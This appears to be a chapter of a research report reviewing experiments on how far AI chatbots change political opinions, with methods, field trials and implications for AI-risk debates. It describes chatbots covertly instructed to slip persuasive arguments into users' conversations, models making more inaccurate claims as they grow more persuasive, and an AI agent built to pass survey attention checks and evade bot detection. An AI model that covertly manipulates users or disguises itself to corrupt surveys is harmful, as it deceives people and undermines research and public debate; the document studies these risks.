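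To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how spread out the answers are:

standardized effect = difference in means ÷ SD

With an SD of 25, the chatbot's 10-point effect is 10 / 25 = 0.4 SD. If the researchers had recruited only opponents of the bill, the SD might have been 15, and the same 10 points would be 10 / 15 = 0.67 SD. A larger standardized effect can therefore come from a sample whose opinions vary less rather than from a more persuasive chatbot.

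Some people never receive the treatment they were meant to get. In the eight-week study, researchers told a chatbot to argue against each user's view of a universal basic income, but only when the subject came up naturally. It mentioned the policy to just 60% of the treatment group. Comparing only those users with the control group would be misleading, because people who chat about jobs and money may differ from people who chat about recipes. The researchers instead calculated the intent-to-treat effect, which compares everyone assigned to the treatment with everyone assigned to the control. It was 0.034 SD. Dividing by the share reached gives an estimate for the users who did encounter the arguments:

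effect on those reached = intent-to-treat effect ÷ share reached = 0.034 / 0.6 = 0.057 SD

This assumes that nobody in the control group received the covert arguments, and that being assigned to the treatment had no effect on the 40% whom the chatbot never reached. The second assumption would fail if the instruction also slanted answers that did not mention a basic income. The 95% confidence interval for the intent-to-treat effect ran from zero to 0.069 SD, so the effect on those reached could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 0.12 SD.

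### Why an average does not count converts

An average effect of 10 points, or 0.4 SD, is not enough to work out how many people switched sides. Suppose anything above 50 counts as support for the testing bill. If everyone moves from 20 to 30, the average rises by 10 points and nobody switches. If one person in five moves from 20 to 70 and the others stay put, the average also rises by 10 points, but 20% switch. If everyone moves from 45 to 55, the average rises by the same amount and everyone switches.

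Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, measured how far beliefs moved separately from whether people changed sides. They asked 304 Americans to judge factual claims and opinions on a slider before and after reading an AI's response. The slider could not rest on the midpoint, so everyone had to take a side. They called movement along the scale a "belief shift" and crossing the midpoint a "belief switch." Very confident responses shifted beliefs but were less effective at making people switch. A campaign trying to win a vote might therefore choose a different message from one trying to raise average concern.

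The eight-week study shows how different the same result can look in different units. At the end, some participants had one overt conversation about a basic income, which moved their attitudes by 0.36 SD, or about half a point on a five-point scale. When the researchers treated one question, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as a vote, the same conversation changed the result by 21 percentage points. They counted neutral answers as votes against, so someone who went from neutral to mildly favorable became a new yes vote. The 21 points may partly reflect how many people started near the cutoff between neutral and favorable.

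### Guessing, dropping out and forgetting

After a chatbot has spent ten minutes defending a testing bill, participants can guess which way the researchers expect their answers to move, and they may answer accordingly. This is called a demand effect. Comparing them with a placebo group that chatted about autumn does not remove it, because the placebo group gets no such hint. Researchers can ask participants afterward what they thought the study was about, or measure something that takes more effort than moving a slider, such as writing to a legislator. Asking how they would vote is a weaker check, because they can change that answer as easily as a slider rating.

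Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but they can become different if people drop out. If those who most dislike the chatbot's argument quit halfway, the remaining participants will look more persuaded than the full group would have. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 1.7% and 3.5% of people dropped out after assignment, with some evidence that the rate differed between conditions. The main results held when the researchers repeated their analysis assuming that everyone who left had kept their original opinion. Long studies lose more people. In the eight-week study, 3,160 people started the treatment period and 2,566 completed the final survey, a loss of 19%.

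Paid participants give a message more attention than a campaign would normally get. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their participants could collect their fee after two turns, yet conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. People were evidently willing to continue once payment had got them to start. Argyle and colleagues warn that their effects, of about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, might shrink among the distractions of ordinary life. Field experiments test whether effects differ between assigned and natural conversations.

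Effects also fade, and persistence is the share of the original effect that remains at a later survey. An effect of 10 points with 40% persistence leaves 4 points. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of conversations with one model, GPT-4o, remained after a month. A single follow-up cannot show whether the effect was still fading or had levelled off. It offers some protection against demand effects, because participants have less reason to please the researchers a month later, although they may remember what the researchers wanted.

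Question wording matters too, and the answer format can change the chance of extinction that people report.

### Language models that take surveys

Researchers who run online experiments assume that the participants are people. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that fills in surveys as an invented person, with an age, income, education, political party and home state newly assigned each time. The agent remembers its earlier answers and can imitate human reading times and make plausible typing errors. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the questions researchers use to catch careless people and simple bots. It declined 97.7% of the time when given tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as reciting the Constitution. Completing a survey with the agent cost about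 five cents, and a standard survey pays $1.50.

Close polls are especially vulnerable to fake respondents. Westwood looked at seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents, and calculated that 10 to 52 fake respondents could have changed which candidate was ahead. The agent normally named China as America's main military rival in 86% of trials, but in only 12% when Westwood gave it a one-sentence instruction never to answer negatively about China. Someone who wanted the public to seem relaxed about AI could presumably write a similar instruction.

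Even without instructions, an agent can bias an experiment by guessing its purpose. Westwood gave his agent a well-known experiment on whether people are less willing to support a military strike when the target is a democracy. The agent guessed the hypothesis in more than 84% of trials. Its support was 57% for striking a non-democracy and 23% for striking a democracy, a gap of 34 points, compared with 9 points in an earlier study of human participants. If such agents made up 5% of the sample, the measured gap would rise only from 9 to about 10 points (0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 34). In a poll of 1,600, the same 5% would be 80 responses, enough to reverse a close result. A moderate share of agents should therefore distort a poll on an AI law more than an experiment on what changes people's minds about the law.

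Westwood showed that this kind of fraud is possible, but not that it is common. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that passing checks in one survey is much easier than going undetected in a managed panel, where companies verify devices and track each member's behavior over time. Westwood's methods support part of this objection, since he generated most of the answers without sending the agent through a live survey page. They also complain that he withheld his code, but he states in his manuscript that he released all of it except the scripts that submit answers automatically. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

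A later study, funded by Prolific, found little sign of AI respondents. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies as probably not written by a human. It flagged about 16% of 400 responses from a 13th, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were poor, which suggests they came from older scripted bots, because the chatbots the researchers tested on the survey did better than people on nearly all measures. In a trial, Prolific's detection tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by humans. The trial does not show that the tool would catch an agent built to evade it. Westwood notes that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outside researchers examine the tool.

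Human participants can also use AI to respond. Westwood cites a 2024 Prolific sample in which 34% of respondents reported using AI to answer open-ended questions. In a persuasion experiment, if a participant pastes the chatbot's arguments into another chatbot and copies back the reply, the two chatbots are debating each other. Researchers can lower these risks by choosing whom to invite, as Westwood recommends. The eight-week study did this by emailing registered voters in three states.

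### Simulated voters

Some researchers use language models as participants because simulated people are cheap and available in any number. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compares them directly with humans. The researchers had AI models argue with 8,913 people about nine topics, including nuclear energy, a ban on disposable plastic and the use of AI in court decisions. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 10, the model argued against their view, and they rated it again. The researchers then repeated the exercise with a language model, o4-mini, playing every voter, and drew its starting opinions from the distribution of the humans' first answers.

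The most successful persuader, Claude Sonnet 4, moved 93.7% of simulated voters in the intended direction but only 63.1% of humans. The average success rate across persuaders was 76% with simulated voters and 51% with humans. The researchers conclude that models cannot directly stand in for people. But persuaders that did well with simulated voters also tended to do well with humans, so the researchers see potential in simulation if someone can correct the bias.

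Subtracting a fixed amount from every simulated result to correct it would leave large errors, because the gap between simulated voters and humans differed widely across models. GPT-4o had the second-highest success rate with simulated voters, at 89.5%, but the second-lowest with humans, at 43.5%. For o4-mini, the rates were nearly equal, at 54.7% and 54.3%. A campaign that used simulations to choose a chatbot could easily pick one that does poorly with humans.

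The human success rates are also hard to interpret by themselves. Any movement in the intended direction counted as success, even a single point on the scale, and the report describes no control group. People who start at 2 out of 10 will often give a higher number when asked again, and the model was pushing them in that direction. Some of the 63.1% might have moved even after a conversation about an unrelated topic.

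An update with the same title, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), tested ten newer models, which succeeded with 82% to 99% of simulated voters. It has no new comparison with humans, so it is unclear whether these models are also better at persuading people. The update also shows that special training can make a model harder to persuade, reducing the average opinion shift of one small model, Qwen-2.5-7b, from 3.56 points to 1.34. How easily a simulated voter is persuaded therefore depends heavily on its training, and using a different model as the voter could produce very different results.

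### Dial tests and deliberative polls

In a dial test, participants watch a speech or advertisement and turn a dial, or move an on-screen slider, to show how they feel about it from moment to moment. Researchers average the ratings and plot them as a line over the course of the recording. A safety group could use a dial test to find the sentence at which an audience loses patience with a warning about extinction. But the dial measures a passing reaction, and a viewer can enjoy a speech without changing her opinion of the bill it supports.

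Deliberative polls take much longer. The political scientist James Fishkin developed them in the 1980s to estimate what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue. Organizers survey a random, representative sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the issue in small groups, question experts who disagree, and then take the survey again. Average opinions often change substantially, and participants learn facts. On complex policies, supporters of the two political parties sometimes move closer together.

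*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used these polls to judge whether AI influences people in a good way. The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. They had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six AI models. Three-quarters discussed one of 12 policy topics and the rest discussed travel. The researchers instructed the models to act as discussion partners and not to persuade. For each proposal, they compared the average change in opinion after the AI conversations with the average change in the original poll.

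Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations, both for general political issues and for proposals about chatbots. The researchers found no such association among people who had discussed travel, so using a chatbot does not by itself explain the result. The six models had very similar effects, even though participants rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most qualities, such as how enjoyable it was.

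However, talking with AI left the average gap between Democrats and Republicans about the same, whereas deliberation had narrowed it by 0.31 points on a 10-point scale. Individual opinions became slightly more spread out after the AI conversations, although the difference from the travel group was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that chatbots may be more likely than fellow citizens with opposing views to tell users what they want to hear, but the study did not test this.

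The benchmark assumes that deliberative polls change opinion for the better, so AI influence is better when it moves opinion in the same direction. Hewitt and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that people can agree on a fair process even if they disagree about policy. They acknowledge that someone must still choose the experts and briefing materials, that the deliberative ideal comes from Western liberal democracy, and that an AI with newer or better information might be right to move people the other way. Even when AI and deliberation move opinion in the same direction, people may have changed their minds for different reasons. The test could also fail to detect a uniform bias. If chatbots raised support for every proposal by one point more than group discussion did, the association between their effects would be just as strong.

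More than half of the proposals concern AI, but they cover matters such as which sources a chatbot should cite and whether it may give offensive answers. Applying the method to AI risk would require a deliberative poll on a question such as a pause or compulsory testing, and the organizers would have to decide which experts to invite. AI researchers disagree widely about the odds of extinction, so the choice of experts could largely determine which way participants' opinions moved, and therefore which chatbots passed the test.

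## Controlled experiments on how far AI conversations move opinion

The largest experiments on AI persuasion deal with British policies, election candidates and charity, so their results apply to AI risk only by inference. In most of them, one conversation of about ten minutes moves the average opinion by several points on a 100-point scale. Most of this shift disappears within a year. Recent models are more persuasive in writing than skilled humans, but researchers disagree about how much of the effect depends on the number of facts an AI supplies.

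### Conversations, messages and elections

Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models argue with British adults about 707 political issues. Conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 10.5 points compared with a control group. That was 3.6 points, or 52%, more than among participants who instead read a message of about 200 words written by the same model. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the conversations were 41% more persuasive than the message. Some of this difference may come from longer exposure rather than the back-and-forth, since the conversations lasted nine minutes on average and most people can read 200 words in about one.

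Argyle and colleagues found that conversation was not clearly more persuasive than a written message. They used the older GPT-4 to try to change Americans' views on immigration or on controversial topics in schools. Some participants read a generic message, and others read one tailored to their background and politics. A third group had a six-turn conversation in which the model argued directly. With a fourth group, the model used motivational interviewing, a counseling technique in which it asks questions and lets people find their own reasons to reconsider. Nearly all of these approaches moved attitudes by similar amounts, though motivational interviewing tended to do worst.

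The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. The experiments by Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect differences of about two points. The generic message moved attitudes by roughly three points, so if conversation had increased that effect by 50%, the gain would have been only 1.5 points, which the experiments could have missed. Argyle and colleagues also told GPT-4 to imitate the way ordinary citizens argue, and the motivational interviews offered no new arguments, so those conversations probably contained fewer facts than the British ones.

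Changing opinions of election candidates is a harder test, because many voters have already chosen one. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. They ran similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles around those countries' 2025 elections. Participants rated their preference between the two main candidates on a 100-point scale. After the conversations, the ratings of people whose chatbots supported opposing candidates differed by 2.9 points in the United States, 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland.

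These figures compare two groups that chatbots pushed in opposite directions, so they measure something different from the similar-looking British figures. Each chatbot's own effect was about half the difference between the groups. In Canada, for example, one chatbot moved people 4.6 points toward Mark Carney, and the other moved people 5.2 points toward Pierre Poilievre.

The effect was probably smaller in the United States because people there already had firm opinions about Harris and Trump. In the American experiment, a statistical model based mainly on people's preferences before the conversation accounted for 94% of the variation in their preferences afterward. Similar models accounted for 79% in Canada and Poland.

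Lin and colleagues also tested a less familiar question, a 2024 Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize some psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without strong views, those whose chatbot argued for "yes" ended up 23 points more favorable than those whose chatbot argued for "no." Even strong opponents moved 15 points toward "yes" compared with a control group, though with only 99 of them, the true figure could be anywhere from 6 to 24 points. Strong supporters moved about 6 points toward "no." Strong opinions seem easier to change on a drug measure than on a presidential candidate, perhaps because people have heard fewer arguments about the measure or because it matters less to their party loyalty.

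In *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), a commentary on the research, Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect on American participants remained a month later. They add that outside an experiment, voters can ignore a chatbot and hear many competing messages. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects do not depend on hiding the chatbot's purpose.

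### Training, instructions and personal data

Hackenburg and colleagues found that larger models are more persuasive, with the effect rising by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. If persuasiveness came mainly from size, only the richest companies could build the most persuasive AI.

Post-training made a larger difference than scale. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an August 2024 version that was presumably the same size. The researchers estimated that a model trained with 100 times the computing power of the largest they tested would be only 3.2 points more persuasive. OpenAI does not publish the details of its post-training, so it is unclear what made the newer version more persuasive or whether the company intended it.

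The researchers also tried two ways of training models to be more persuasive. The first, having models imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment, added almost nothing. The second used a reward model, a separate AI trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would move the reader's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small, freely available model, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. The largest gain from post-training in the study was 51%.

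The reward model helped the large commercial systems much less, adding 0.6 points on average. The researchers suggest that these systems write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less to choose between. The technique therefore mostly benefits people with few resources. A small group that wanted to attack or defend an AI law could build a highly persuasive model without any AI company's permission, and company rules against political manipulation would not apply to it.

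Persuasiveness also depended on the instructions the models received. The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight instructions, including a basic one to be as persuasive as it could. Telling the model to supply plenty of facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for the basic instruction. Two techniques that human campaigners use did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which connects a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views at length before offering arguments.

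Personalizing the conversations raised the effect by only 0.4 points on average, and no version added more than one point. In some conversations, the model knew the participant's initial opinion and their reasons for it. In others, the researchers also used details such as age, education, party and trust in AI to train the models or choose their replies. Argyle and colleagues likewise found no clear benefit from tailored messages, although their experiments were too small to detect a gain of 0.4 points. In Poland, a chatbot without personal information was slightly less persuasive, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

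These experiments cover only facts that a person could fill in on a form. A companion chatbot that has talked with someone every day for a year would know much more, and the user might be attached to it. The experiments therefore don't test Barnes's scenario, in which companies use such companions to turn users against regulation.

### AI against human persuaders

Until recently, the evidence suggested that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) concluded that the main advantage of language models was producing persuasive content of roughly human quality quickly and cheaply.

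*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and reached a similar conclusion. On average, AI was 0.02 SD more persuasive than humans, a difference indistinguishable from zero. If opinions on a 100-point scale had an SD of 25, that would be half a point.

The results behind this average vary a lot, and the studies are old by the standards of the field. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message, so the AI lacked the advantage of conversation. Nearly half of the participants came from one study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025). One of its experiments compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 30- to 60-second campaign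 advertisements and found almost no difference.

Chen, Kalla and Le, who worked on that study, later repeated the comparison with newer models and got a different result. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people. The topics were a $15 federal minimum wage and lower tuition at state colleges for immigrants without legal status. On tuition, a video advertisement raised the share of people in favor by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive overall and xAI's Grok 4 the least, but every model in the comparison was more persuasive than the advertisement.

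The evidence on the minimum wage is weaker because a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page. The researchers instead took a figure from their earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants. They estimated that the advertisement would have moved 5.9% of people, compared with 13.6% for the chatbots. They attribute the change since the earlier study to progress in AI, but they did not test Claude 3.7 Sonnet again, so differences in the instructions or participants may also have contributed.

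An advertisement is also a weak comparison, because it is short and cannot respond. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared models with skilled human persuaders. Across its four experiments, 6,923 participants had 18,978 written conversations with an AI or a human, without knowing which. The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies they thought they could argue best, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another group was selected through a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm also served as persuaders, and had typically had about 10,000 conversations with the public over their careers.

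| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the first two experiments, the researchers estimated each person's effect separately, and even the best human debater was 4 points less persuasive than the AI. The AI was also more persuasive on all ten policies.

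The fourth experiment measured behavior. Canvassers from the same firm, which had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, competed with Claude Opus 4.6 for donations to the charity. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked with a canvasser gave about 7 pence more on average, and those who talked with Claude gave about 21 pence more. An AI safety group could presumably use a chatbot to raise money, though giving away part of an unexpected pound is much easier than making a monthly donation.

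The conversations all took place in writing between strangers. Canvassers may rely on their voice and presence, and the researchers note that AI's lead may not hold against persuaders whom people already know and trust. The experiment also blocked pasting, so the human persuaders had to compose every message on the spot, while in a real campaign they could have used prepared answers.

In September 2026, the researchers contacted participants again. Among the 2,782 people who answered the policy questions, typically ten months after their conversations, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and by then neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

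The remaining 1.9 points suggest that demand effects do not explain the whole result. But if a campaign used a chatbot in January to argue for an AI testing law, little of the effect would probably remain in November. The campaign would have to reach people close to the vote or talk with them repeatedly, and the study did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

### Many claims, delivered quickly

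Several of these experiments suggest that AI is persuasive because it supplies many relevant claims in a short time. Researchers measure this as information density, the number of checkable factual claims in an AI's replies. Across the eight instructions that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, each additional claim per conversation was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points in persuasion. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. The researchers estimate that information density accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasion across their experimental conditions.

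Lin and colleagues tested how much persuasion depends on facts and evidence by telling some chatbots not to use them. The gap between people who had talked with opposing chatbots shrank from 10.0 points to about 4.2 in Canada, and from 9.9 points to about 2.2 in Poland. When the chatbot for Karol Nawrocki, the right-wing candidate in Poland, argued without facts, his own supporters moved about 3 points toward his opponent.

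In the first debate experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies of 54 words on average, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. In the second experiment, the researchers limited some AI conversations to roughly the debaters' speed and length. This reduced the number of claims from about 37 per conversation to 12 and cut the AI's effect on opinion by 4.2 points.

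The researchers also coached 43 of the debaters before this second experiment. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters could talk with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person's opinion, and check what the AI would have written at any point. They then made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their effect on opinion rose by about one point, which could be due to chance. They still lost to the unrestricted AI by 4.1 points but tied almost exactly with the slowed AI.

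This test cannot fully separate the effect of the number of claims from the effects of speed and length, because the researchers restricted both speed and length. Participants who talked with the slowed AI rated it lower mainly on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, which fits the information-based explanation. They also rated it as more humanlike, but this apparently did not make up for the loss.

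The debaters' results suggest that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. The reported increase implies that the coached debaters made about five factual claims per conversation, fewer than half as many as the slowed AI, yet they were just as persuasive. They may have chosen better points or responded more closely to what the other person said. Human skill still seems to matter, but an AI can outweigh it by writing more.

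It is also unclear why making many claims persuades people. Each claim might add a little support, or a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument that matters to a particular reader. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims in it. The researchers say their data fit all three explanations. The difference affects how one judges the result, because a voter learns something when she finds the one fact about an AI law that bears on her own job, but not when she is merely impressed by the number of facts.

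Chen and colleagues found evidence against a simple version of the theory. They gave AI models Hackenburg and colleagues' instruction to use facts, and it did not make the models more persuasive overall. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. They then had another AI rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Conversations that relied more on named sources and numbers did not change opinions more. The strategy most strongly linked to persuasion was urging people to act, for instance by calling a state representative.

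That link may be reversed, since a chatbot might suggest calling a representative only once the user has begun to agree. The researchers did not assign strategies at random, so they cannot tell which caused the other. The drop for GPT-5 is harder to dismiss, because they did assign the instructions at random. Newer models may already supply plenty of facts unprompted, and asking for more may leave less room for other things they do well. If so, the experiments against debaters and canvassers may understate how persuasive the newer GPT models can be, because they used the same kind of instruction for every model that argued about policy.

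### Persuasion and accuracy

Persuading people with facts is less worrying if the facts are true, so Hackenburg and colleagues checked them. They used one AI to pick out 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations and another, with web search, to rate their accuracy from 0 to 100. Two professional fact-checkers also rated a sample of 198 messages, and their scores agreed closely with the AI's. The researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate, and 81% did.

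Accuracy usually fell when persuasiveness rose. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy dropped similarly. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older version, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower. Using the reward model to choose replies made the open models more persuasive and slightly less accurate. GPT-4.5 also made more inaccurate claims than GPT-3.5, which was over two years older.

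The researchers then looked at the 500 conversations that they predicted would be the most persuasive, based on the model, training, instructions and personal data. These moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The AI made about 22 claims in each, of which about 30% were inaccurate, compared with between five and six claims in the average conversation, of which 16% were inaccurate. People in the 500 conversations therefore heard about six or seven inaccurate claims instead of about one, but also about three times as many accurate ones.

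The false claims do not seem to make the models more persuasive. In one test, a large Llama model told to make up information made more inaccurate claims than when it was told to use real facts, but it was no more persuasive. David Rand, a co-author of both 2025 studies, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." A more likely explanation is that a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of sound ones and starts adding doubtful ones.

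If so, developers could reduce the inaccuracy without losing much persuasive power. One result supports this. Training open models to imitate successful conversations raised their share of accurate claims by about 5 percentage points without making them less persuasive. But a campaign that measures only changes in opinion has no reason to reduce inaccuracy, because false claims do not seem to make its messages less persuasive.

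In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, people were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied when more of its claims were inaccurate, and they felt they had learned just as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. This counts against Mercier's argument that people are good at checking what they hear, at least when the claims arrive quickly and concern facts they do not already know. Some models in the study were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so the choice of model can matter a great deal.

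Errors can also be more common on one side. According to Vargiu and Nai, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made considerably more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-leaning ones. This held across countries and models, even though the researchers had told the chatbots to stay factual. A debate about AI laws could have a similar imbalance if models have more or better information about one side's case, but these election findings don't show which side that would be.

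### What carries over to AI risk

Opinions about AI laws are probably easier to change than opinions about presidential candidates, because AI is a fairly new political issue, few voters rank it among their main concerns, and many have never heard the arguments for or against mandatory incident reports. In this respect, a vote on an AI testing law would resemble the Massachusetts drug measure more than the race between Harris and Trump. The experiments comparing AI with human experts also support this prediction, since AI's lead was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the policy.

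The "yes" and "no" chatbots in Massachusetts both talked to people without strong views, and the 23-point gap shows how much depended on which chatbot a person talked to. Opinions that move this easily can also move back. In a real campaign, a voter who hears a case for a pause may hear an equally fluent case against it days later. These experiments gave each person only one side, so they cannot show where opinions would end up after people heard both.

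The content of the arguments is a bigger difference. A chatbot arguing about the minimum wage can cite employment figures, prices and the experience of other states. One arguing for a law on incident reports can cite similar facts, such as past accidents, published safety tests and companies' promises. But the case for a pause depends much more on forecasts. If chatbots persuade mainly by supplying many concrete facts, they may be more persuasive about modest laws than about a pause, whichever side they argue for.

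Being hard to check may not make a forecast less persuasive. People could not reliably spot false claims about ordinary policies, even though they could have found the correct figures with a web search. The difficulty matters more afterward, when errors need correcting. If a chatbot invents a wage statistic, a journalist can expose it and users can correct their beliefs, but nobody can show today that an estimated extinction risk of 10%, or of 0.1%, is wrong.

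The usual measures of accuracy would also miss much of the problem. Hubinger did put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%, so an automated fact-checker would rate that claim as accurate, but the rating would confirm only that Hubinger holds this view. A chatbot could quote ten worried experts to one person and ten unworried experts to another, get a perfect accuracy score both times, and leave the two people with opposite beliefs. A study of AI risk would need to check whether a chatbot represents the range of expert opinion fairly, as well as whether each quotation is real.

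AI is also an unusual persuader on this subject because it argues about systems like itself. In an exploratory analysis of the Canadian experiment, Lin and colleagues found that chatbots had more influence on people who generally trusted AI. If the same is true for AI risk, chatbots may be better at alarming people than at reassuring them, because people who need reassuring often distrust AI and would be harder for it to persuade. This assumes that people who are relaxed about AI keep listening when a chatbot warns them about it.

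## Field experiments and AI persuasion in ordinary use

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers pay people to talk with a persuasive chatbot. In ordinary life, few people start such a conversation unpaid. The most realistic experiment so far found that a chatbot's covert arguments barely changed its users' opinions, and campaigns that use AI to text voters get replies from only one or two people in a hundred. None of this evidence is about opinion on AI risk. The closest subject is universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, which some people in the AI industry have explored as a response to job losses from AI.

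### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested whether a company could change its users' political views by secretly altering its chatbot's instructions. They built an assistant with many of the features of ChatGPT or Claude, including web search and voice conversations. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. People who already used a chatbot could import a file of their preferences to personalize the new assistant. For four weeks, participants did paid tasks with the assistant, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

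The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of these people to three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 people used an assistant that covertly argued against their view of a basic income, and the others used an ordinary assistant. The researchers assigned 632 of the others to have a single conversation, during the final survey, with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations on any topic.

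The researchers chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it fits into conversations about work and money. AI developers also have a stake in it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, chairs OpenResearch, a nonprofit that has studied basic income as a response to unemployment caused by AI. The researchers reason that an AI company is more likely to steer users toward a policy it favors than to take sides on abortion, where it has no obvious interest. By the same reasoning, AI companies would have even more reason to steer users' views on AI regulation, which affects them directly.

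The covert instructions told the assistant to add one or two sentences for or against a basic income when a conversation was about jobs, taxes, automation or poverty. It could do this at most once per conversation, and only where the remark fitted. A second AI model checked the remarks, and the system deleted closing paragraphs that seemed forced.

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter these arguments, but after five weeks only a third had. To create more openings, they added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics to the home page for all three groups. By the end, the assistant had mentioned a basic income to 60% of the covert group. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks. Even with these changes, the subject came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

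Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one overt conversation moved them by 0.36. In the hypothetical vote on a basic income, the covert arguments changed the result by about one percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the overt conversation changed it by 21 points.

### Why the covert arguments did so little

Low exposure explains only a small part of the difference. Among the people reached, the estimated effect was still only about 0.06 SD. When Velez and colleagues restrict exposure to conversations in which the assistant clearly argued its assigned side, they get 0.068 SD. Both are less than a fifth of the overt conversation's effect, so even the people who received the covert arguments mostly kept their opinions.

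The same two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, could persuade people in a separate experiment on Prolific, where single conversations devoted to a basic income moved opinion on it by 0.56 and 0.82 SD. But in a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named the policy came to only about 54 words, compared with 212 in an overt one. If AI persuades mainly by supplying many relevant facts, it has little room to do so in one or two sentences of an answer about household budgets.

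Hearing the arguments more often did not seem to change opinions more. The researchers used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings the assistant would have to make its arguments. The third of participants with the most predicted openings later had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. This is weak evidence about repetition, because even the group with the most openings heard the arguments fewer than two times on average in eight weeks. A chatbot that argued its case every few days might have a larger effect.

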